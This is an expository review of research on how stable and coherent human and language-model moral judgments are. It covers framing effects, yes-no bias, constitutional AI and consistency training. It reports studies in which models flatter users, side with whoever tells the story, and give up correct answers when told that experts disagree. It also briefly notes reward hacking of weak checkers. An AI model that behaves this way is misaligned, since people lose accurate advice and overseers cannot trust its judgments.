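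Haste doesn't seem to explain the reversals. In the choice between ten years and twenty, people averaged 13.7 seconds when they departed from their usual answer and 9.1 seconds when they gave it. Boerstler and colleagues used the Bradley-Terry formula to estimate how much priority each person gave to each patient, and found that people's answers were less stable when the two patients' priorities were close.

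If people answer each survey question only once, a near-tie and a firm conviction are recorded in the same way. Researchers need cases where years of life and time on the waiting list nearly balance to learn how someone weighs them, so they can't avoid this problem by using only easy pairs.

Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate statistical model to each person's answers in each session, and compared the models' predictions for every pair of patients. Predictions from models of the same person in different sessions matched about 80 percent of the time, not much more than the 73 percent for models of different people. Some of the disagreement comes from fitting each model to only sixty answers, since even models of an imaginary person who always followed fixed rules matched only 89 percent of the time.

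Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, repeated the survey on a larger scale. They analysed 404 people who completed at least three sessions, and found that people changed their answers to repeated questions about 6 to 20 percent of the time, depending on the question. They then trained AI models to predict individuals' choices. One type of model, based on the Bradley-Terry formula, had an error rate 16 percentage points higher for the least stable people than for the most stable, and its predictions for the least stable people also tended to get worse with time after training.

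These error rates measure how well a model predicts what people will say, so a model that copied a person's prejudices could still have a low error rate. They also don't show which of a person's answers the model ought to predict. Many people relied on fewer facts about the patients in later sessions. Keswani and colleagues couldn't tell from the choices alone whether these people were getting tired or working out what mattered to them, and they conclude that researchers need to ask people for their reasons.

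### The form of the question

The form of the question can matter as much as its timing. In the experiment on gruesome killings, support for the killing that saved 100 lives was 60 percent when people chose and 92 percent when they filled in a missing number. If a company treated those percentages as labels for one pair of answers, the gap between the answers' scores would be 0.41 using the choices and 2.44 using the filled-in numbers. Participants judged dilemmas, not chatbot answers, so the effect on professional raters may be smaller or larger.

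Reward models also show framing effects. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) used ten reward models to score every word and word fragment in their vocabularies as an answer to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The scores distinguished more sharply among positive words than among negative ones. When the question was negative, the pattern reversed, much as framing changes which features of a choice people attend to.

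The ten models also ranked the words very differently, although their developers had trained them for similar purposes. Several gave low scores to words for groups of people, such as "homosexuals", perhaps because training against harmful language had taught them to penalise the words themselves. A company that uses only one reward model wouldn't notice these differences.

### Framing effects in language models

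If these errors survive training, they should show up in the finished systems. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large language models show amplified cognitive biases in moral decision-making*, looked for them in large language models, the systems behind chatbots. Dolan (2025) reports in *New research reveals hidden biases in AI’s moral advice* that they gave 13 moral dilemmas to four models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, and to 285 Americans. The models had a stronger preference than the people did for doing nothing, whether or not acting would break a moral rule.

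The models also tended to answer "no" however the researchers phrased the question. 404 Media's *Fine-Tuning LLMs For ‘Good’ Behavior Makes Them More Likely To Say No* illustrates this with a person whose roommate has a serious problem during an important call. One version of the question asks whether the person should leave the call to help, and the other asks whether the person should stay on the call rather than help. Answering "no" to both rules out both options. People in the study didn't show this bias. The models showed it again in a second experiment with reworded dilemmas and in a third with everyday conflicts from an internet forum.

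Such a model might favor the word "no", favor whichever option comes last, or tend to reject whatever the question proposes. In *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, Huang (2026) tested ten newer models to distinguish between these explanations, using twenty dilemmas and 1.35 million trials. Huang reversed the questions, changed the order of the options, and replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B. On Huang's scale, −1 means that a model always answers "no" to both a question and its opposite, and +1 means that it always answers "yes" to both.

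Claude Sonnet 4.5, with extended reasoning switched off, scored −0.91, of which the word "no" accounted for −0.70 and its position for −0.21. With neutral labels, GPT-5.6-Luna, also without reasoning, had a pull of +0.42 towards affirming whatever the question proposed. It nevertheless scored only −0.08, presumably because a pull away from the word "yes" hid this bias. A developer who checked both models by reversing the questions would have approved GPT-5.6-Luna and worried only about Claude Sonnet 4.5.

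Every model had at least one of these biases in every setting Huang tried, although all of them were small in Claude Opus 5 at its maximum reasoning setting. The models did better when they could state a decision in their own words, which a second model then classified. These decisions closely matched the models' ratings of the same options on a numerical scale (the typical correlation was 0.87). Much of the yes-no bias therefore seems to come from the answer format, and the models' underlying judgments seem steadier, though not necessarily correct.

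In *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, Oh and Demberg (2025) changed the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" and got different moral answers from language models. They concluded that earlier claims about what these models judge right and wrong were untenable.

Changing how a story is narrated has a large effect too. *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (van Nuenen and Sachdeva, 2026) had four models decide who was at fault in 2,939 personal conflicts from a forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly. Trivial edits, such as a change in the weather, altered 7.5 percent of the verdicts. This is hardly more than chance, since 4 to 13 percent of verdicts changed when the models judged the same text again. Retelling the story in the third person, or in a plainer first person without the forum's slang, altered 24.3 percent.

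If the retold stories are morally equivalent to the originals, at least half that share of the verdicts in these comparisons, or about 12 percent, were wrong. Not every change was a reversal, because the models chose among five verdicts. Some verdicts changed only from "the other person is at fault" to "nobody is at fault".

The instructions affected the models' verdicts even more than the narration did. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva asked for the verdict before the explanation, asked for it afterwards, or gave no instructions and classified the advice the model gave. A model gave the same verdict on a story under all three methods only 35.7 percent of the time.

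Hwang, Kim and colleagues (2026) show in *Framing Matters* why such figures need a baseline. They reworded moral, medical and legal cases to frame them differently, and reported that 28.6 percent of decisions changed on average. But paraphrasing the same cases without trying to frame them also changed many decisions. Their main tests used three small models.

| Change to the description | Decisions that changed | After a plain paraphrase |
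|---|---|---|
| Emphasis on particular values | 36–47% | 18–22% |
| Emphasis on short-term or long-term effects | 23–38% | 16–23% |
| More vivid language | 9–17% | 11–19% |

Vivid language had no more effect than an ordinary paraphrase. Emphasizing values had a much larger effect, but some of that effect may be reasonable. In one example, the rewording turned "a post with harmful ideology" into a contested idea that opens a debate, and a moderator could fairly treat the two differently.

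The same doubt applies to emotion. In *Do Emotions Influence Moral Judgment in Large Language Models?*, Saim and Jiang (2026) added a feeling to short descriptions of actions, such as buying a purebred puppy "feeling joy" or "feeling remorse", and asked seven models to rate each act from 1 to 7. In the most sensitive model, a small one, positive emotions raised ratings by 1.21 points on average and negative ones lowered them by 1.15. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Flash changed much less. On a second set of cases, which had agreed answers, the added emotion led models to rate an unreasonable claim above a reasonable one in up to 20 percent of comparisons.

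Contrary to the pattern, remorse made acts seem more acceptable. Many people would judge a remorseful person less harshly because that person at least recognises that something may be wrong, though Saim and Jiang call the result paradoxical. The reversals on cases with agreed answers are better evidence of error, because the same emotion was added to both claims in a comparison.

### Human data or training?

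The evidence only partly supports the idea that language models have these biases because people do. People in the study by Cheung and colleagues also preferred inaction to some extent, so the models may have picked up this bias from people and exaggerated it. But people had no general tendency to say "no", and human raters did not respond to the added emotions in the way that Saim and Jiang's models did. The raters' response fits the weak effects that psychologists have found for incidental disgust.

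People's and models' moral judgments also respond most to different considerations. Sauter and Schirmer (2026), in *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment*, gave 22 models dilemmas about breaking a moral rule, such as killing a gang leader to save hostages. They varied the dilemmas by stressing the good consequences, describing the victims' suffering, or making the hostages the agent's own family. Each change made most models more likely to favor breaking the rule. Stressing the consequences had the largest effect on most models but the smallest on the 132 people in a parallel survey. Making the victims family or friends had the largest effect on people, about 12 percentage points. These changes may well be morally relevant, so the shifts needn't be errors, but models that simply copied human reactions should have responded most to the same changes.

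Cheung and colleagues looked for the source of the biases by comparing three versions of Meta's Llama 3.1. One was trained only to predict text, another had further training as a chatbot, and a third, Centaur, had further training on data from psychology experiments. As Dolan reports, the chatbot had strong biases towards inaction and answering "no", and the other two did not. So in this model, at least, the biases seem to have come from the training meant to make it behave well.

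Human raters can still introduce moral errors into a chatbot, including errors that no rater would make when judging a dilemma, because training uses their opinions about how a chatbot should talk. For example, a rater may reasonably prefer a cautious "no" to a confident "yes". Another rater, who sees the opposite question, may prefer "no" for the same reason. Together they reward contradictory answers without either of them noticing.

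One comparison within one family of models can't show that this is the usual cause. Other biases appear earlier in training. *Relative Value Encoding in Large Language Models* finds that, in choices with no moral content, models favour options that did well relative to their alternatives, sometimes over options that pay more. It reports preliminary evidence of this bias even in models with no chatbot training or human feedback. A developer therefore can't infer a model's errors from what psychologists know about people, and has to test the model itself.

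### Tasks with an independent checker

In mathematics and programming, developers can reward a model without relying on raters' judgments. They can have a proof checker test every step of a proof, or run a program to see whether it gives the right output. Suppose that 90 percent of raters find a faulty proof more convincing than a correct one. A reward model trained on their judgments would score the faulty proof 2.2 points higher, and training would lead the model to produce more proofs like it. A proof checker would reject the faulty proof regardless of how convincing raters found it.

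Optimisation can still exploit a bad checker. If a developer tests a sorting program on only three lists, a program that stores the three correct answers will pass. Shapira and colleagues treat a biased reward in such settings as a failure to specify the task properly, whereas in training on human preferences it reflects what the raters preferred. The developer can find the fault in the sorting program by trying a fourth list. A proof checker likewise can't verify that a theorem expresses what the mathematician meant, but other mathematicians can check this by reading it.

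Some parts of moral advice can be checked against outcomes. Doctors can follow patients after a transplant to find out how many years of life they gained, and compare those results with a system's predictions. But no follow-up will show whether ten extra years for one patient should count for more than another patient's longer wait, so the developer has to ask people.

Shapira and colleagues suggest that developers could avoid some of the raters' biases by using explicit rules, or a second model that supervises the first. This could well reduce flattery, since fatigue and the pleasure of being agreed with don't affect a rule against endorsing false beliefs. But people still have to write the rules, and anyone writing one about promises or kidneys will rely on their own moral judgments.

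## Whether making AI judgments more coherent makes them more correct

A developer who has to rely on human moral judgments can at least check what a system learns from them for contradictions. If a chatbot tells one user to keep a promise and another, in the same circumstances, to break it, the developer can spot the problem without knowing which answer is right. Reflective equilibrium also starts from such conflicts. In *Wide Reflective Equilibrium in LLM Alignment*, the philosopher Matthew Brophy (2025) argues that AI developers have unintentionally arrived at something like this method.

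### A constitution in three places

Brophy's main example is constitutional AI, a training method from Anthropic. A model criticises and rewrites its own answers according to a written list of principles, called a constitution. An AI system, instead of a human rater, then compares answers using the same principles, and the model learns from these comparisons. Brophy matches the parts of wide reflective equilibrium to training roughly as follows.

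| Wide reflective equilibrium | Training |
|---|---|
| Initial moral judgments | Text from books and the internet, with all its contradictions |
| Considered judgments | Raters' preferences, hand-picked examples, draft principles for a constitution |
| Principles | The constitution, and the habits of response the model learns |
| Background theories | Ethics, law and science, but also the constitution and the reward model |
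| Mutual adjustment | Repeated rounds of testing, criticism and retraining |

The constitution appears in three of the five rows, which is a problem if the rows are supposed to check one another. Daniels required background theories to have independent support, and a constitution can't independently support principles it contains.

The second row is also generous in treating raters' choices as considered judgments. People hold considered judgments with confidence, but a paid rater who picks the better of two chatbot answers may have no firm moral view about either.

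Brophy himself lists several ways in which the analogy with reflective equilibrium fails. The designers do the reflecting, while the model only changes its outputs. Companies mostly want safe behaviour, whereas reflective equilibrium is meant to produce justified beliefs. And in constitutional AI, the answers may change to fit the constitution while the constitution stays fixed. Brophy would let difficult cases count against the constitution, for instance by having people review it when conflicts persist.

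Companies sometimes rewrite their principles. Philosopher Seth Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* describes how Anthropic replaced its early, rather eclectic constitution with a far more ambitious one. A company that revises its constitution because a case went badly is closer to Rawls's method than one that never does. But it will still use its own moral judgment to decide whether the principle or its judgment about the case was wrong.

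### Repairing a contradiction

A model can end up with contradictory judgments even if each person it learns from is consistent. Suppose three people consider whether Sam may break a promise to a friend.

| | Breaking it would hurt the friend | If it would hurt the friend, it is wrong | Breaking it is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
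| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The most common answers contradict one another, even though each person's answers are consistent. A model that learns the most common answer to each question will therefore give the answers that breaking the promise would hurt the friend, that breaking it is wrong if it would hurt the friend, and that breaking it isn't wrong.

Betz and Richardson (2022) traced some of the contradictions in language models to this effect. They developed a remedy inspired by reflective equilibrium, in which a model trains itself to be more consistent. This reduced logical incoherence and improved the model's confidence levels, and they call the result "epistemically superior".

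A coherent set of judgments is clearly better than a contradictory one in one respect, since a contradictory set must contain a falsehood. But a model can make the majority's answers about Sam consistent by changing any one of the three. Two of those changes keep the answer that Sam may break the promise, and the third reverses it. If breaking the promise is wrong, a model could become perfectly consistent by changing a true answer about the friend's feelings and keeping the false answer about the promise.

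The philosopher Matthieu Queloz has a deeper doubt about relying on coherence. Truths about the physical world support one another, so a model can use some of them to fill gaps and correct errors in what it has read. Queloz argues that moral truths may not support one another this way. Liberty and equality might both matter, for example, without any further principle that sets how much of one is worth how much of the other. Removing contradictions would still be worthwhile, because two moral truths can't contradict each other. But a model that looked for a tidy theory behind all its verdicts might discard a true one because it didn't fit.

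### Training a model on its own best arguments

In *Consistency Is Not Validity*, De Kuthy Meurers, Parisi and Bohnet (2026) of Google DeepMind tried a less direct way of improving moral judgment. They hoped that a model trained to argue well would also judge well. They took 156 dilemmas from four nineteenth-century novels and used a logic program to check that each involved two duties that someone could fulfil separately but not together.

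They then gave the dilemmas to a small model from Google's Gemma 4 family. For each dilemma, the model wrote eight answers from the standpoint of an assigned theory, such as utilitarianism or virtue ethics. It then compared the quality of the arguments in every pair of answers, in both orders, which took 56 comparisons. If its preference changed with the order, the researchers counted the pair as a tie. They turned the wins and ties into scores, subtracted a penalty for length, and trained the model to write more answers like those that scored well.

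The model judged arguments passably well. On pairs of arguments that people had already rated, its choice matched theirs 78.5 percent of the time when it chose the same argument whichever was shown first, and 93 percent of the time when people's preference was strongest.

The researchers tested whether the model's moral judgment had improved, using three sets of questions that were not used in training. The first contains ambiguous dilemmas with two options, which they presented in both orders. The second consists of posts asking for advice about everyday conflicts. In the third, the model chooses the moral of a fable from five answers. They also tried showing the untrained model four examples of good answers instead of training it.

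| | Before training | After training | Four examples, no training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict changes with the order of the options | 14.3% | 6.6% | 2.1% |
| Advice is indirect | 25.5% | 6.2% | 0.1% |
| Sides with whoever tells the story | 45.3% | 44.0% | 26.8% |
| Accepts the user's framing | 5.2% | 7.5% | 29.0% |
| Picks the right moral for a fable | 56.5% | 53.4% | Not tested |

Training halved the reversals and made the model far more direct. Its answers contained more words like "must" and "should", and fewer like "because". But the model sided with the narrator about as often as before, more often accepted the user's description of the problem, and did slightly worse on the fables.

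The fall in reversals improves accuracy only if more of the dilemmas it affects settle on the right answer than on the wrong one. Suppose the model answers 1,000 dilemmas twice each, once in each order, and each dilemma has one right answer. Before training, it reverses itself on 143, getting each of those right once and wrong once. After training, it reverses itself on only 66 of the 143, and its verdicts on the rest of the 1,000 stay the same. If it now gets the other 77 right both times, it gains 77 correct answers out of 2,000, or about 4 percentage points. If it gets them all wrong both times, it loses as many, and if they split about evenly, its accuracy barely changes.

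The result for narrators differs slightly from what the study's title suggests. The researchers gave the model both sides of a conflict and counted how often it sided with the narrator both times, which is inconsistent because it tells both parties they are right. So the training improved one kind of consistency, barely changed another, and made a third worse. When the trained model again compared arguments that people had rated, its preference depended on their order in 38.5 percent of pairs, up from 29.9 percent.

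De Kuthy Meurers and colleagues suggest that a model rewarded for reaching a verdict will start from the easiest premise available, which is usually the one the user supplied. This would explain why the four examples made the model both the most direct and by far the most accepting of users' framing. The researchers haven't tested this explanation.

The drop on the fables is weaker evidence about morality than it looks, because these questions test comprehension as much as moral judgment. A reader can know which moral goes with "The Ant and the Grasshopper" without knowing whether that moral is true.

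The model was also very small, equivalent to one with about 4.5 billion adjustable parameters. A version with 31 billion was much steadier as a judge of arguments, but nobody has put it through the same training. The researchers trained each version of the small model only once, although two variations on the method also reduced reversals without reducing flattery. They rewarded good arguments rather than consistency, so the result is weak evidence about what would happen if a developer trained a large model to be consistent in many ways at once. But it does show that a developer can't treat fewer reversals as a sign of better moral judgment.

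### Do models rank moral wrongs?

Lazar gives a good reason for wanting coherent models anyway. AI agents will face situations unlike any in their training, and people can't write a rule for each. Users have some basis for predicting what a model will do in a new case if its judgments fit together. Otherwise, its justifications may be improvised, and its behaviour in familiar cases is a poor guide to what it will do in new ones.

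This argument is about predictability, and a model could be predictably wrong. Even so, consistent mistakes are easier to find and correct than erratic ones.

*Do large language models rank moral values?* (Wasson, Song et al., 2026) tested a minimal form of coherence called transitivity. If a model judges cruelty worse than disloyalty, and disloyalty worse than disrespect, it should judge cruelty worse than disrespect. If it doesn't, its judgments can't come from any ranking of how bad these things are.

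The researchers gave five models pairs of short descriptions of wrongdoing and asked which was worse. Each description was of an act that violated one of seven principles, such as fairness, loyalty or care for people's physical well-being. A set had 21 pairs, one for each combination of two principles. Six levels of severity, two orders of presentation and five models made 60 sets in all. For each pair, the researchers read off the probability the model gave to each answer.

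In 36 of the 60 sets, the more probable answers fitted a single ranking. Coin tosses would produce a ranking in only about one set in 416, because just 5,040 of the 2,097,152 ways to answer 21 either-or questions about seven things fit one. But only 8 sets passed a stricter test that required a probability of at least 90 percent for every choice, and 6 of those came from GPT-5.2.

Swapping the order of the two descriptions also changed the ranking, or the places where it broke down, in 26 of 30 comparisons. At one level of severity, the model Grok ranked physical harm first with the descriptions in one order and second to last with them in the other.

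Most of this disorder vanished when Wasson and colleagues averaged each model's answers over all its sets. Four of the five models then had a clear ranking, with physical harm as the worst violation and disloyalty as the least bad.

| | First order | Reverse order | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A is worse than B | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| B is worse than C | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| A is worse than C | 40% | 90% | 65% |

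In the first order, the model usually judges A worse than B, B worse than C, and C worse than A, so its answers form a cycle. In the reverse order, the cycle runs the other way. Neither set of answers fits a ranking, but their average ranks A worst and C least bad. A developer who looked only at averages would attribute to the model a ranking that it doesn't give in either order.

The researchers had to switch off the models' extended reasoning to read the probabilities, and models that reason first may do better. Passing the test wouldn't show that a ranking is correct, because a model that always judged disloyalty worse than torture would also pass.

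Lazar and two colleagues used a test with slightly more moral content. They wrote series of seven statements in which a feature that makes an outcome better, perhaps the number of people helped, increases step by step. They then had models choose between each statement and various unrelated ones. A model with coherent preferences should choose a statement more often as that feature increases. The best models scored between 70 and 80 percent, while a model with no chatbot training scored 10 percent. In this respect, training has made models much more coherent. The models did best on subjects close to their safety training, though, so their coherence may not extend to the unfamiliar cases where Lazar most wants it.

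Some reports of incoherence are less convincing. Nokhiz, Ruwanpathirana and Nissenbaum (2026), in *Incoherent by Design?*, report contradiction rates of up to 78 percent in three small models. They asked about four scenarios, each with three wordings inspired by the same school of moral philosophy, and translated the answers into formal logic to look for conflicts. The 78 percent is seven of nine pairs of answers to a single scenario, about lying to a mother with dementia who keeps asking for her dead husband. Over all four scenarios, 9 of 36 pairs conflicted when the wording stressed duties and 7 of 36 when it stressed consequences.

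Some of those conflicts are doubtful too. One version of the dementia question includes the claim that lying violates a duty to tell the truth. Another includes the claim that telling the truth puts a rigid rule above the duty to protect a vulnerable person. A model answered that the right choice depends on motives and consequences in the first version, and on weighing honesty against harm in the second. Nokhiz and colleagues count these answers as a failure to align, but a sensible person could give both.

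### Accepting correction

A model that never changed its answers would be very consistent but would also keep its mistakes. Ideally, it would change its answer when a user is right to disagree and keep it when the user is wrong. Kim and Flanigan (2026), in *Right or Wrong, Models Comply*, asked nine models, of which GPT-4o was the most capable, to choose between two answers to factual and moral questions. They then repeated the questions with a note claiming that experts, or most people, favoured one answer.

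On factual questions, the notes led models to correct 40 percent of their wrong answers and abandon 32 percent of their right ones. On moral questions, these rates were almost equal, at 36.8 and 37.1 percent. Asking the models to reason briefly first raised both rates to about 51 percent, and telling them to judge independently cut both to about 17 percent. Kim and Flanigan conclude that models can't distinguish good moral corrections from bad ones.

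A simpler explanation is that the models' first answers had nothing to do with the right ones. Before anyone pressed them, the models gave the benchmark's answer to only 50.3 percent of the moral questions, about what coin tosses would achieve. If a model is right only by chance, we should expect it to give way equally often whether its first answer was right or wrong.

The chance-level result is suspicious because even on moral questions where at least seven of the nine models agreed, they matched the benchmark only about 51 percent of the time. This pattern would appear if the models often picked the same letter whatever the question said. The results may therefore reflect the question format more than how models handle moral criticism.

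### Judging the reasons

It may be a mistake to concentrate on verdicts. *Beyond Verdicts*, by Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar, surveyed 69 papers that evaluate the moral competence of language models. All but one looked at verdicts, and 52 compared those verdicts with a reference answer, such as the majority view of paid raters. *Beyond Verdicts* objects that reasonable people disagree about most complicated moral questions, so there is often no agreed answer to compare with.

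They would rather ask whether a model is reasonable. A reasonable model reaches verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats similar cases alike, and makes understandable mistakes. The first requirement rules out a model that consistently recommends killing people at random, which would pass a test of coherence alone. But someone has to decide which verdicts are acceptable, and that decision relies on moral judgments as much as a reference answer does.

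Checking a model's reasons can expose errors that aren't visible in its verdict. A model might correctly advise someone to keep a promise, but only because it has misread who made it, and it would give bad advice if the details changed. The stated reasons can expose such errors only if they produced the verdict, and Snoswell and colleagues found no paper that had tested whether they did.

Kim and Flanigan's study gives some reason to doubt that more coherent judgments are more correct. It examined 250 cases in which a model reasoned briefly about a factual question and then followed a misleading note. In about 35 percent of these, the written reasoning reached the right conclusion but the final answer contradicted it. The same happened in only 16 percent of 250 similar moral cases. More often, the note had already influenced the reasoning, so the reasons matched the verdict and both were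 wrong by the benchmark's standard.

Another danger is that a developer who rewards good reasons will get reasons that only sound good. The DeepMind experiment rewarded arguments for both their logic and their style, and the model learned to give firm instructions.

### When people prefer the machine's advice

People often rate AI moral advice highly. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and others, Americans rated ethical advice from GPT-4o as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct than advice from The Ethicist, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah's *New York Times* column. In an experiment by Lazar and his colleagues, judges rated models' analyses of twelve moral cases at least as highly as people's, without knowing who had written each one.

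These results are evidence that AI moral advice isn't obviously foolish. How much more they show depends on whether people are better at recognising good moral advice than at giving it. They may be, just as someone who can't write a proof can sometimes follow one. But Lazar doubts that such ratings deserve much weight, because the length and style of the advice often influence them.

Suppose that half the answers in an advice column are right, and that readers approve of 80 percent of the right ones and 60 percent of the wrong ones. Then

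chance that an approved answer is right = 0.8 / (0.8 + 0.6) ≈ 57%

Now suppose a chatbot is also right half the time but writes so well that readers approve of 95 percent of its right answers and 90 percent of its wrong ones. They approve of 92.5 percent of its answers overall, compared with 70, but the chance that an approved answer is right falls to 0.95 / (0.95 + 0.90), or about 51 percent. Approval is evidence of correctness only to the extent that people withhold it from wrong answers, and good writing can make them less likely to do so.

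Expert standards are harder to satisfy with style alone. Lazar describes a project in which philosophers wrote detailed criteria for marking analyses of hundreds of moral cases, such as which considerations a good analysis should mention. The best models' analyses met about 60 to 70 percent of these criteria. When Lazar and a colleague asked models to write marking criteria of their own, the models scored as high as 89 percent. These results are better evidence of skill than popularity is, because they show that models notice most of what philosophers consider relevant. However, two analyses can mention the same considerations and reach opposite verdicts.

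To test how much ratings depend on the writing, researchers could have one model argue both sides of the same dilemma, equally well and at equal length, and ask different people to rate each answer. If both answers got the same high marks, the marks would reflect the quality of the writing rather than the verdict. The test would work best on dilemmas where nearly everyone agrees on the answer before reading any advice, because researchers could then measure how highly people rate a persuasive case for the wrong side.
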